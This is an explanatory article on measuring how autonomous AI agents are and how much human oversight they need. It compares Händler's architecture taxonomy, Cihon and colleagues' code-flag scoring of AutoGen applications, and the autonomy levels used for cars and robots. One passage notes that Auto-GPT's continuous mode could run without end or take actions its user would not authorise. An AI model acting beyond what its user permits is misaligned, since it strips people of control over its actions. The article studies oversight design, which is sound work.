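# Measuring how autonomous an AI agent is, and how much human oversight it needs

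## What does it mean to call an AI agent autonomous?

An AI agent is a system built around one or more AI models that takes actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. For example, a program that searches train timetables, picks a train and buys the ticket is an agent, while one that only answers a question about train times usually is not. Autonomy, in the broad sense, is the degree to which an agent decides and acts without someone else deciding for it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring autonomy would help people judge what harm an agent could do, choose controls before they deploy it, and settle who is liable afterwards.

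Researchers have not agreed on what "autonomous" means, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the field, found no standard definition even of "agent". The survey treats autonomy as one of five dimensions along which a system can be more or less agent-like, together with interaction with an environment, learning, pursuit of goals and consistency over time.

Even when a system is fully specified, it may not be obvious how autonomous it is. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models, has a setting named human_input_mode. Under "always", an agent seeks a person's input after every step. Under "never", it doesn't wait for anyone once it has started. (A third value, "terminate", leaves a person only the decision to stop.) A developer might build an agent to clean up a customer database, then run it on "always" on Monday and on "never" on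 Tuesday. The model, tools, machine and goal stay the same, but a person approves each change only on Monday. The agent would get the same score on both days under a scheme that measures what it is able to do, but different scores under one that measures how people have set it up. Even "always" doesn't guarantee that a person responds at each step. As Cihon and colleagues point out, the agent may carry on after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply.

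### The parts of an agent

Most disagreements about an agent's autonomy are about which part of the agent to look at. The model, usually a large language model, produces the plans, the choices among tools and the judgment that a task is complete. It contributes ability, so an agent with a weak model will get stuck and need human help whatever its settings.

Orchestration code, also called scaffolding, is the ordinary software around the model. It passes the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and determines when it stops. It also contains the human-input setting and limits on how many automatic replies an agent may give or how many rounds of messages a group of agents may exchange.

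An agent's tools determine what actions it can take. An AutoGen system with no tools can only converse, while one with a search tool can also fetch web pages. A system that can execute code can in principle do anything that software can do, including controlling physical machinery. The environment limits how far those actions reach. Code that runs locally can change the machine it runs on, whereas code inside a Docker container (an isolated compartment on a computer) cannot directly alter the host machine, although by default it can still reach the internet.

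The last part is the user, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In the paper's example, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, and the chatbot calls on a specialised medical agent. The chatbot is now the medical agent's user. The medical agent could consult its user at every turn without any person seeing the exchange, so an agent that involves its user does not necessarily have human oversight.

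Feng and colleagues also use design sketches, rather than experiments, to show that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its model. Each sketch has the same agent, with the same model, tools and environment, handling a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes, across five levels from operator to observer. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code. Two levels up, the agent drafts the plan, does the reading and asks the user which areas deserve a closer look.

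### Automation, capability, agency and authority

Four neighbouring ideas get mixed up with autonomy, and the schemes in use do not all separate them in the same way.

*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) distinguishes automation, which means doing a task without human input, from autonomy, which means making decisions about the task without human intervention. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), written for a working group on robots at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that nobody credits a washing machine with high autonomy just because it needs no help during a cycle. SAE International's standard for cars, J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), grades automation, and SAE Update (2022) reported that the engineers behind the standard regard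 "autonomous" as a deprecated word.

Capability, or how well an agent performs tasks, is different from autonomy. An agent with excellent benchmark results has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run alone on simple, well-scoped work. The distinction is clearer for today's software agents than it was in robotics. Huang and colleagues define autonomy as a machine's own ability to sense, analyse, plan, decide and act towards its assigned goals. A robot that plans better is more autonomous by that definition but only more capable by the definition of Feng and colleagues, although they grant that capability can influence autonomy.

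Agency here means the range of actions an agent can take. Feng and colleagues use two examples to show how it differs from autonomy. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums with no one watching, has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent has more agency because it has many tools, but less autonomy because it deliberately keeps asking its user for feedback to help it choose its next actions. Most people would worry more about the second agent going wrong, which suggests that autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk.

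Delegated authority is what someone has permitted the agent to decide. Suppose a purchasing agent has a tool that can pay any invoice, but a manager only allows it to pay those under 500 euros. If the manager raises the limit, the agent's authority grows while its tools and skill stay the same. In robotics, the terminology volume of the same framework, NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), names degrees of delegated authority. In "human-delegated" operation, people step in mainly at the level of tasks, while in "human-supervised" operation, they monitor and give direction mainly at the level of the whole mission. The volume also describes a machine partly by the human independence "that can be allowed" in its missions, a phrase that covers both what the machine can do and what people will let it do.

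A person's formal authority over a system can differ from how they act. In the SAE standard, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Similarly, a user who approves every step an agent takes without reading any of them still has formal authority over the agent.

### Two definitions that come apart

The discussion below relies mostly on two narrower definitions. Händler, who studies systems in which several language-model agents divide a goal among themselves, defines autonomy as independence from the rules and mechanisms that the system's architects have fixed. It depends on whether the agents decide how to split the work, whom to involve and in what order, or whether a designer decided this beforehand. He says explicitly that even at the top of his scale, autonomy does not mean independence from the user.

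Cihon and colleagues use the term "decision autonomy", taken from earlier work by Walsh and others, to mean a system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. They chose it because they want to inform the governance of deployed systems, and regulators already think about autonomy this way. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to a system's independence from human involvement.

People usually describe human oversight in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human off the loop, no one is involved while the agent acts. A 2021 scale by Simmler and Frischknecht, which Cihon and colleagues reproduce, splits the last case in two. Off the loop, the system acts and then informs a person, while out of the loop, it acts without informing anyone.

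Händler's definition and that of Cihon and colleagues can classify the same agent in opposite ways. Four ways of building a system that pays invoices illustrate this.

| | A clerk approves each action | Nobody oversees the run |
|---|---|---|
| **The architect fixed every step** | The script reads the invoice, extracts the total and waits for a click. Low on both definitions. | The same script pays everything overnight. Low for Händler, high for Cihon and colleagues. |
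| **The agents work out the steps** | The agents decide what to check and how to share the work, and put each action to the clerk. High for Händler, low for Cihon and colleagues. | The same agents pay without asking. High on both definitions. |

Of the two mixed cases, the overnight script is close to what Händler calls rule-driven automation, and the agents that consult the clerk are close to what he calls user-responsive autonomy. Companies' definitions of an agent differ in a similar way. According to Lassiter and Bent, OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. The overnight script might meet OpenAI's definition, but it would not meet Anthropic's.

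The two schemes as a whole differ less than their definitions do. In an overview of his architecture, Händler describes autonomy as freedom from both predefined rules and human supervision, which blurs his own distinction. Cihon and colleagues treat the orchestration of agents as part of oversight, and they score a system higher when its agents' interactions are open-ended than when a developer has specified them in advance, which is very close to Händler's criterion.

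Still, the difference matters when deciding how much oversight an agent needs. A score for decision autonomy roughly measures how much oversight an agent gets, but can't by itself show whether that is enough. Händler's definition is closer to a measure of how far a designer could have foreseen the agent's steps. Less foreseeable agents probably need more oversight, other things being equal, but often they aren't. The overnight script's steps are foreseeable, for example, yet it could pay a thousand fraudulent invoices.

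### Why one ladder was not enough

The best-known scale for grading machines' independence is the SAE scale for cars, which existed well before language-model agents. SAE International defines its six levels by the roles of the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. At Level 0 there is no driving automation. At Level 1 the system supports the driver with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, under continual supervision. At Level 3 the system drives under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 it drives under defined conditions and does not need a person to take over. At Level 5 it drives in all conditions in which humans can. Engineers call the defined conditions the operational design domain, and ANSI (2018) lists geography, traffic, speed and type of road among its possible limits. A level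 describes the feature in use rather than the car as a whole, much as the database agent's autonomy depended on the day's setting.

The levels on this scale measure several different things. The step from 1 to 2 automates a second control, the step from 3 to 4 removes the person as fallback, and the step from 4 to 5 removes the limits on the environment. A shuttle that can only circle a campus at walking pace can therefore be at Level 4, above a Level 3 car that handles motorway traffic. Engineers can accept this because every vehicle on the scale has the same job, but AI agents have different jobs.

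Surgical and other medical robots have a similar scale, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017 and Cihon and colleagues summarise. It also runs from 0 to 5, and it mainly grades how decisions are divided between human and robot. At level 2, the human keeps discrete control of each task. At level 3, the human selects a plan and oversees its execution. At level 4, the system makes the decisions under human oversight. A level 4 medical robot therefore still has a human supervisor, while a Level 4 car does not need one, so the same number can mean different amounts of oversight in the two fields.

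The NIST working group, which began meeting in 2003, abandoned the idea of a single scale of autonomy. It had to cover ground vehicles, aircraft, boats and submersibles, in uses from warfare to searching collapsed buildings, and a count of human interventions would have ranked a simple machine with an easy job highest. Huang and colleagues therefore describe each machine on three axes. Mission complexity includes time limits, required precision and the need to collaborate. Environmental complexity includes terrain, weather, obstacles and signal interference. Human independence is how much of the sensing, planning and deciding the machine does for itself. Each axis score is a weighted average of more detailed measures, such as the percentage of a mission that the machine's onboard processors plan and execute. The group also renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual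 autonomous capability".

One could average the three axes into a single index, but Huang and colleagues judged that such an index would probably be over-simplified. They also postulated that a mission's risk grows with the gap between what it demands and what the machine can do. That gap may lie on any of the axes, and an average would hide which one. The three-axis scheme is harder to apply than a simpler one, though, because the axes overlap and the group left open how to measure several of the abilities that make a machine independent of people.

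Later schemes for AI agents also used several dimensions, but different ones. Cihon and colleagues reviewed regulation and scales from other industries, and derived two broad groups of attributes: the impact an agent could have, given its possible actions and its environment, and the oversight it operates under. Händler found that existing taxonomies either covered single autonomous systems or predated language-model agents, and that none examined autonomy and alignment together across a system's architecture. His alternative scores twelve features of the design separately.

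## How are task management, collaboration and context interaction scored?

Händler scores each of his twelve features from 0 to 2 on both autonomy and what he calls alignment. The full version of his taxonomy dates from October 2023. He presented a shorter version, *A Taxonomy for Autonomous LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Architectures*, at a conference the same year. Both versions contain the same table of scores, but only the full one includes the scoring criteria.

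### The two scales

The autonomy score depends on whether the architects decide in advance how the work proceeds or the agents decide during a run. The alignment score depends on whether users can adjust the system's behaviour and, if so, how late they can do so.

| Level | Autonomy | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Static. The architects' rules determine the process. They may contain options and loops, but the agents cannot change them during a run. | Integrated. The architects built in whatever constraints exist, and users cannot alter them. |
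| **1** | Adaptive. The agents adjust the process within a framework that the architects set, but not beyond it. | User-guided. Users can set conditions, rules or boundaries before a run starts. |
| **2** | Self-organizing. The agents devise the process themselves, perhaps on top of a very generic framework that they can modify. | Real-time responsive. Users can adjust the system during a run, and it can ask for their feedback or decisions at critical points. |

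Suppose a group of agents has to translate a long technical manual. At autonomy level 0, the program always splits the manual by chapter and sends each chapter to the same translating agent. At level 1, the agents can choose between two procedures the architects prepared, splitting by chapter or splitting by topic. At level 2, the agents might look at the manual and decide that someone has to compile a glossary before translation starts. The customer could follow and correct the work at any of these levels.

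In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system's behaviour fits human intentions and values. Händler starts from that meaning but narrows it to two features of a system's design, who sets the constraints and when. For example, a customer-service system might be allowed to grant refunds of up to 100 euros. If the architects wrote that limit into the program, alignment is at level 0. If the shop's owner enters the limit each morning before she starts the system, it is at level 1, and if she can change the limit while the system is handling a complaint, it is at level 2. The size of the limit doesn't affect the level. Händler acknowledges that the scale does not reflect the quality or effectiveness of a constraint, so a score of 0 covers both a system with strict built-in limits and a system with hardly any.

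He ranks later adjustment higher because people find out what they need to constrain as they go. Architects can't foresee every task, so they can only set broad limits. A user about to start a run knows the task, but may describe it ambiguously or leave something out, and may not notice until the system has gone off course.

Any autonomy level can occur with any alignment level, and Händler names each of the nine pairings. For example, "bounded autonomy" is autonomy level 2 with alignment level 0.

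### Four viewpoints and twelve aspects

Händler looks at a system from four viewpoints, adapted from Kruchten's 1995 "4+1" model, a standard way of describing software architecture. Task management is the part the user sees, where the system breaks a goal into tasks, hands them out and combines the results. Collaboration is how the agents interact while they do this. Agent composition covers which agents exist and how they are related. Context interaction is how the agents reach and use outside resources, such as search engines, databases and other AI models.

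Each viewpoint contains several aspects: three each for task management and collaboration, four for agent composition and two for context interaction, making twelve in total. Each aspect is scored on three levels of autonomy and three of alignment, which gives nine options per aspect and 108 in all. A complete description of a system includes one option for every aspect, so there are 9¹², or about 282 billion, possible descriptions.

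Händler takes this number as a sign of how complex such systems are. It is better read as an upper limit, because he also argues that the aspects depend on one another, so they cannot all vary freely. For example, what agents can do with outside resources depends on which resources the system gives them. The seven systems he scored have only six different sets of scores, because two received the same score on every aspect.

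### What earns each level

The three aspects of task management are decomposition (how a goal becomes a list of tasks), orchestration (which agent gets which task, and in what order) and synthesis (how the partial results become one answer). At level 0, these follow a script. MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company, is at level 0 for orchestration because the work always passes through the same phases, from requirements through design and coding to testing, with a dedicated agent for each. Auto-GPT, an early general-purpose agent that pursues goals its user types in, is also at level 0 for orchestration, even though it can reorder its task list after each completed task. This is because a single agent carries out all the tasks in order of priority.

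At level 1, the agents help to manage a procedure that the architects defined. HuggingGPT uses a language model as a controller that selects and combines other AI models. It always goes through planning, model selection, execution and response, but the controller can adapt this process to the request, so Händler puts its orchestration at level 1. At level 2, the agents decide for themselves how to divide up and solve the problem. All seven systems reach this level for decomposition. For example, Auto-GPT writes its own task list when a user asks it to find out which electric bicycles sell best in Austria.

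Users could in principle adjust task management too, for example by limiting how finely the system splits a goal. AgentGPT, another general-purpose agent, gets alignment level 1 for decomposition because users can add their own tasks to its list.

Collaboration consists of the communication protocol (which agents exchange messages, and in what order), prompt engineering (how agents assemble the text they send to a language model) and action management (how they delegate tasks, carry them out and evaluate the results). In CAMEL, one agent plays a user who gives instructions and another plays an assistant who follows them. What they write depends on the task, but they always alternate in the same way, so the protocol is at level 0. MetaGPT's agents also follow a set sequence, but optional feedback cycles let them refine earlier work, so its protocol is at level 1. At level 2, agents would design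 the protocol themselves. For example, three agents trying to fix a difficult software bug might agree to work on it separately and then vote on the best fix. None of the seven systems lets its agents do this.

Prompt engineering is typically at level 1, because the agents fill in and adapt templates that the architects wrote. Action management is typically at level 2, because the agents choose the next action and how to perform it. Alignment for collaboration is about whether users can change things like the prompt templates, or say which actions they prefer the agents to take.

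SuperAGI is a general-purpose system that can run several agents at once. Its agents work in parallel and never collaborate, so Händler scores its communication protocol at level 0. This use of level 0 is a weakness, because the same score then covers both agents that communicate by fixed rules and agents that don't communicate at all.

Agent composition is scored on how agents are created, how they get their roles, how they use memory and how their network is organised. At level 0, the architects determine all of this. At level 1, agents can copy themselves, extend their skills or connect to further agents. At level 2, they can define new types of agent to suit the task. SuperAGI gets level 2 for roles because its agents' roles adapt closely to the goal. It gets alignment level 1 for memory because users can cap the context window (the amount of text the model takes in at once).

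Context interaction is scored separately for resource integration, which is how tools, data and models become available to the agents, and resource use, which is what the agents do with them. The two scores often differ. Auto-GPT gets level 0 for integration because its set of tools is predefined, but level 2 for use because its agent decides which tools to use and when. HuggingGPT gets level 2 for both. It can draw on the large pool of models that developers publish on the Hugging Face platform, so it may pick a model that no architect anticipated.

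None of the seven systems scored level 1 for autonomy on either of these aspects. At that level, the architects connect some resources and prepare access to others, which the agents can add when a task requires them. A holiday-planning system might start with only train timetables and connect itself to a prepared weather service when someone asks about a hiking trip. For alignment, SuperAGI scored level 1 on both aspects because its users can authorise tools and upload data before a run.

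Level 0 is ambiguous here too, and the consequences are more serious. Under Händler's criteria, it includes systems with no outside resources, so a chat program without tools and a script that opens and closes the valves of a chemical plant would both get 0 for resource use.

### Seven systems from 2023

Händler scored seven open-source systems. He read each system's technical documentation and any research papers, reviewed its code and tried it out, paying particular attention to what users could adjust before and during a run. He added Zapier, a commercial service for automating office workflows, as a contrast. Zapier's users define the steps themselves, and a language model only helps with limited tasks such as writing an email or, if the user turns this on, breaking a goal into steps.

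The table shows the autonomy levels. Auto-GPT shares a column with BabyAGI, a similar general-purpose agent, and SuperAGI shares one with AgentGPT, because the agents in each pair have the same scores.

| Aspect | Auto-GPT, BabyAGI | SuperAGI, AgentGPT | HuggingGPT | MetaGPT | CAMEL | Zapier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Orchestration | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
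| Synthesis | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Communication protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt engineering | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action management | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role definition | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory use | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network management | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource integration | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
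| Resource use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The seven systems were much more alike than their different purposes would suggest. All seven left task decomposition to the agents, and six also left them action management and tool use. The agents' surroundings were mostly static, with six of the seven systems at level 0 for communication protocol, memory, network and resource integration. A typical 2023 agent could therefore decide what to do and which of its tools to use, but it could not acquire new tools or change how it worked with other agents. The systems varied most in how they created agents and assigned roles.

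The alignment scores are low. Each of the seven systems has twelve scores, and of the 84 in total, 72 are 0 and 12 are 1. No system reaches level 2 on any aspect. Auto-GPT, BabyAGI, HuggingGPT and MetaGPT score 0 on every aspect. SuperAGI has six scores of 1. AgentGPT has three, although its autonomy levels are the same as SuperAGI's, and CAMEL also has three.

Zapier has the least autonomy and seven scores of 1 for alignment, more than any of the agent systems. In a sense, its users have the most control, but Händler points out that they are writing the instructions Zapier needs to run at all, which is different from steering a system that already has its own plan.

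These scores describe how the systems were designed and don't measure how well they worked, so a system keeps its level 2 for decomposition even if its runs fail. While trying the systems out, Händler occasionally saw one refine the same solution endlessly, or two agents get stuck in a conversation that never finished. Other runs reached a dead end because a task needed a resource that the agents couldn't get.

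This description is now out of date. The original Auto-GPT is now "AutoGPT Classic", in which the user still has to authorise every action, according to AutoGPT's documentation. The project has become a low-code platform, where people build an agent by connecting blocks that each perform a single action, according to its README. Such an agent would probably lose the level 2 for decomposition, because a person now lays out the steps, and gain level 1 for alignment. Its scores would then be closer to Zapier's than to the original Auto-GPT's.

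Other developers have gone the opposite way. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) describes the architecture of 22 systems and finds that the coding agents of four major providers share one design. A central agent reasons about the next step, calls a tool, looks at the result and repeats this until it judges the task complete. It can also hand parts of the work to subagents. Weber notes that some agent systems write their subagents' prompts. By Händler's criteria, these systems would probably score level 2 on both prompt engineering and role definition, as only HuggingGPT did in 2023.

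### Why a total misleads

The autonomy levels in the table are ordinal. Level 2 means more autonomy than level 1, but nothing in the criteria makes the step from 1 to 2 as large as the step from 0 to 1, or a step in memory use equivalent to a step in tool use. Adding up the levels, which Händler does not do, treats them as quantities. Out of a possible 24, the sums are 18 for HuggingGPT, 12 for SuperAGI and AgentGPT, 11 for MetaGPT, 9 for Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, 6 for CAMEL and 1 for Zapier.

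The size of the steps between levels does not affect the ranking of these systems, whether level 2 is worth three points or ten, as long as every aspect counts the same. But the ranking does depend on which aspects are counted. SuperAGI is only one point ahead of MetaGPT, yet they differ on six of the twelve aspects. SuperAGI's agents take on roles to suit the goal and have some influence over who does what, but they never work together. MetaGPT's agents have fixed roles in a fixed sequence, but they can revisit each other's work and have more freedom in combining the results. If agent composition is left out, MetaGPT leads by 10 to 9.

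A plain sum gives more weight to categories with more aspects, although nobody chose that weighting. Agent composition contributes up to 8 of the 24 points because Händler divided it into four aspects, while context interaction has two and contributes up to 4. For someone worried about what an agent might do to the outside world, context interaction should probably count for more than agent composition.

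A total also discards most of the information in the scores. Of the 531,441 possible combinations of autonomy levels (3 to the 12th power), 73,789 add up to 12, which is SuperAGI's total.

HuggingGPT does not necessarily need more oversight than Auto-GPT, although its total is twice as high. HuggingGPT works through a finite process and returns an answer. Auto-GPT had a "continuous mode" in which it acted without asking permission, and its documentation warned that in this mode it might run forever or do things that its user would not normally authorise. None of the twelve aspects covers how long a system can keep running by itself.

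### How far to trust the scores

Händler assigned all the scores himself, so agreement between raters, usually measured with kappa, can't be calculated. Repeating the scoring now would also be difficult because his reference for Auto-GPT, for example, gives a code repository and a year but no release number.

Some of the scores seem inconsistent with the text of Händler's own paper. The table gives CAMEL autonomy level 1 for prompt engineering and for action management, but his description of the system gives it level 2 on both. If the description is right, CAMEL's total rises from 6 to 8. It would still rank last among the seven systems, but all seven would then have level 2 for action management. Händler also contradicts himself on AgentGPT, reporting in one passage that users cannot adjust the agent's role and in another that they can customise it. BabyAGI has zeros for alignment throughout,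 although he mentions that users can configure a few constraints on its use of the language model. Those zeros may be justified, because he generally excludes the language model itself from his alignment scale.

The alignment scores for Auto-GPT are more doubtful and matter more. In its normal mode, Auto-GPT stopped before each action and waited for the user's permission. Händler gives no credit for this because, as he describes it, the user could only permit the action or halt the system. That is defensible, since stopping a system isn't the same as adjusting it. But his definition of level 2 includes asking for the user's decision at critical points, and a request for permission looks like an example of that. Weber, who regards Händler's alignment scale as a finer-grained version of what she calls user control, counts users' confirmation of a system's actions as control.

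Users may also have been able to do more than Händler describes. In one copy of AutoGPT's code, the program prints its next command and waits for the user to type something. Typing "y" approves the command, "y -5" approves five commands in a row, and "n" ends the program. The program treats anything else as feedback, so it doesn't run the command and adds the user's text to the message history that the model receives before choosing again. A user who typed "use the 2022 figures instead" would have adjusted the system's behaviour during a run, which is what level 2 alignment requires. The usage instructions in a README for AutoGPT also list giving feedback as an option, along with authorising commands and exiting.

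The copy of the code has no version number, so the release that Händler tried may have lacked this option. If that release had it, Auto-GPT should probably have received alignment level 2 for action management at least, and his most prominent finding, that no system could be adjusted during a run, would be wrong. SuperAGI may also have been adjustable during a run, as an undated README advertises an "Action Console" through which users give agents input and permissions.

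The findings about autonomy are less fragile. Decomposition is at level 2 in all seven systems and resource integration is at level 0 in six, so a few errors of one level would not change the overall pattern. Level 0 allows options and loops, and level 2 allows a generic framework, so the rater still has to decide when a framework is generic enough. HuggingGPT's orchestration is at level 1 because its four phases are fixed. Auto-GPT also has a fixed cycle, in which separate agents create, prioritise and execute tasks, but its decomposition is at level 2. Both scores are reasonable, but a second rater might reasonably draw the boundaries between levels elsewhere.

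The level names are not enough to decide such cases, and later authors use similar names more loosely. *MALBO* (2025), a work on optimising teams of agents, describes a framework with the same four viewpoints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) sorts systems into "adaptive" and "self-organizing" autonomy, but cites one work under both. Its example of adaptive autonomy is an agent that changes its communication style to suit the social context, which does not show whether an architect determined the process.

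Weber relates Händler's autonomy scale to a property that takes less judgement to assess, the number of times a system calls an agent to complete one task. The architect sets that number in advance in a conventional workflow, whereas in the loop that today's coding agents use, the model determines it by deciding when the task is complete. Someone who reads the program can usually tell whether the architect or the model determines the number. But this test would give the same result for a coding agent and Auto-GPT, while Händler's twelve aspects would show where they differ.

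## How can an agent's code be scored without running it?

Händler's scores depended partly on trying each system out. Cihon and colleagues wanted a method that needs only the source code. A rater checks a short list of settings in an agent's orchestration code and converts their values into scores, without running the agent. Cihon and colleagues presented an early version at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and the full paper followed in February 2025.

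### Reasons for not running the agent

The usual alternative is run-time evaluation, which measures an agent by observing what it does while it operates. Cihon and colleagues point out that a test run can do harm, for example if an agent with access to a real mailbox sends something it shouldn't. Run-time evaluation also costs money, because someone has to build a test environment and pay for the model's work. Code is available before the agent runs, so a developer can find a risky setting before deployment. A rater can also check the same list of settings in many agents, or in successive versions of one agent.

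Testers can limit the harm by giving an agent fake accounts and an isolated machine, so cost and scale are probably stronger reasons than safety to score code without running it. A regulator studying how developers set up the agents on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, could not run them all. Inspecting code might cover a large part of them, but the regulator would still need access to the code of commercial agents.

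Code inspection misses anything that appears only when the agent runs. Feng and colleagues accept it as a preliminary evaluation, but object that it doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact.

### Five attributes and their code flags

Cihon and colleagues built the method around AutoGen, which then had over 35,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub and more than 2,300 dependent projects. They score five attributes in two groups, impact and oversight. Impact covers actions (what the agent can do) and environment (where it can do it). Oversight covers orchestration (how the agents' interaction proceeds and ends), human in the loop (when the agents consult a person) and observability (what people can see of the agents' work).

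Raters assign each attribute one of three levels using code flags, which are settings or patterns in the source code. "Higher" always means more autonomy, so an application with no logs scores higher on observability than one with a good dashboard. The table gives the criterion for each level and, in brackets, its flag.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | Conversation only (`code_execution_config=False`) | Preconfigured tools (`code_execution_config=False`, plus a system message with "execute the function") | Code execution, which permits any action (no `=False`) |
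| **Environment** | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power (`use_docker=True`, no `browser_config`) | A Docker container, which protects the host machine (`use_docker=True`, with `browser_config`) | The internet and the local machine (`use_docker=False`) |
| **Orchestration** | Predetermined interaction (a limit of 1 or less, or never called) | Flexible but finite interaction (a limit above 1) | Unbounded interaction (no limit) |
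| **Human in the loop** | Agents always consult the user (`ALWAYS`) | Agents consult the user about termination (`TERMINATE`, or a mixture of modes) | Agents never consult the user (`NEVER`) |
| **Observability** | Dashboards or explanations for users (a configured display) | Logs (caching, logging or tracing) | No logs (nothing similar in the code) |

For orchestration, the limit is `max_rounds` for a group of agents or `max_consecutive_auto_reply` for a single agent. For observability, raters search the code for words such as "log" and "display".

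Some flags only loosely match their criteria. The flag for tools depends on a phrase in the system message, the model's standing instructions. An agent that has tools could therefore get a "lower" score for actions if its developer worded the instructions differently. For environment, the criterion for "lower" mentions limits on internet access, but the flag only requires that no browser is configured, so code inside a Docker container could still download a web page.

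The orchestration flag treats a missing limit as no limit, which isn't always right. AG2, a project that maintains its own version of AutoGen's code, documents a built-in cap on automatic replies that applies when the developer leaves the setting empty. But unbounded systems do exist. Cihon and colleagues mention AutoBuild, an AutoGen feature that can let a system create subagents without end.

The settings also interact. According to AG2's documentation, the cap on replies has no effect when the human input mode is `ALWAYS`. According to AutoGen's tutorial, an agent in `TERMINATE` mode asks for input only when it meets a condition for ending the conversation. The person can let the conversation end or continue it by replying, which resets the count of automatic replies. A cap of 12 replies therefore limits each stretch without human input, but not necessarily the whole run.

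Cihon and colleagues left out some features they consider relevant to autonomy, including how specific an agent's goals are, how it deals with other agent systems and what it falls back on when something fails. These depend on the model or the deployment, so the orchestration code contains little information about them.

### An invoice agent

Suppose a company uses AutoGen to build an agent that handles invoices. The agent has registered tools for reading an invoice, looking up the supplier and making a payment. It works in a Docker container and has a browser for checking suppliers' websites. The configuration might look roughly like this:

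```
code_execution_config = False
system_message        = "... execute the function ..."
use_docker            = True
browser_config        = {...}
max_rounds            = 12
human_input_mode      = "TERMINATE"
logging               = on
```

This agent scores "middle" on all five attributes. It can use its tools but can't run code of its own (actions). The container protects the host machine, but the browser gives the agent access to the web (environment). Its interactions can vary from run to run, but they stop after 12 rounds (orchestration). It consults a person when it is about to finish (human in the loop). It keeps logs but has no dashboard to show a clerk what it is doing (observability).

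The sketch is simpler than real code. In AutoGen, `use_docker` applies to agents that execute code, and the invoice agent doesn't execute any. Its container would have to come from how the company deploys the whole program, so a rater who only searched for `use_docker` would miss it.

Editing one line can change one score without affecting the others. With `NEVER` in place of `TERMINATE`, the agent would score "higher" on human in the loop and "middle" on the rest. But some important changes don't affect the scores. If the company removed the payment tool, the agent could only look things up, yet it would still score "middle" for actions, because the flag doesn't distinguish between a tool that reads invoices and one that pays them. The `TERMINATE` setting also provides less oversight than "middle" implies, because the agent may already have paid by the time it consults anyone.

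### Ten applications

Cihon and colleagues tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen. Five were the most-starred projects that depend on AutoGen. They chose the other five, including AutoGen Studio, because they considered them uniquely significant. Three researchers scored all ten and then settled on consensus scores.

| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human in the loop | Observability |
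|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio | Higher | Higher | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Composio | Higher | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Sibyl System | Higher | Higher | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Dream Team | Higher | Middle | Middle | Higher | Lower |
| GraphRAG Ollama | Middle | Lower | Lower | Lower | Middle |
| AutoTx | Middle | Middle | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Letta | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
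| h2oGPT | Higher | Higher | Middle | Middle | Lower |
| Langflow | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| GPT-Academic | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower | Middle |

Of the ten applications, eight scored "higher" on actions, seven on environment, seven on human in the loop, three on orchestration and none on observability. Going by these scores, half of them (AutoGen Studio, Composio, Sibyl System, Letta and Langflow) could run any code on the local machine without consulting anyone.

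That is less alarming than it sounds, because AutoGen Studio and Composio are platforms on which users build their own agents, with varying degrees of autonomy. Their scores may reflect what the platform permits rather than what a typical agent on it does. Cihon and colleagues say that later work could separate platforms from applications. The sample is also small and weighted towards popular projects, so we can't infer much from the proportions about AutoGen applications in general.

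The paper's text says that no system received a "lower" score on actions or observability, but its table gives five systems a "lower" score on observability. The table is probably right, since Cihon and colleagues attribute the result to open-source developers caring about transparency and therefore keeping logs, which would explain why no system scored "higher".

Two of the human-in-the-loop scores are harder to explain. Dream Team and GraphRAG Ollama each have one subagent that requires a person's input, while the subagents that carry out the work don't involve anyone. Under the flags, a mixture of modes counts as "middle", but the consensus was "higher" for Dream Team and "lower" for GraphRAG Ollama. The raters may have based each score on the subagent they thought mattered more. That might be sensible, but a second team using only the published flags would probably get different scores.

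The human-in-the-loop attribute has another problem, which better flags might not solve, because the input mode doesn't record what kinds of action require approval. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several ways of retrieving information is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click, and they suggest that the answer might depend on those kinds of action.

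### Did developers keep the defaults?

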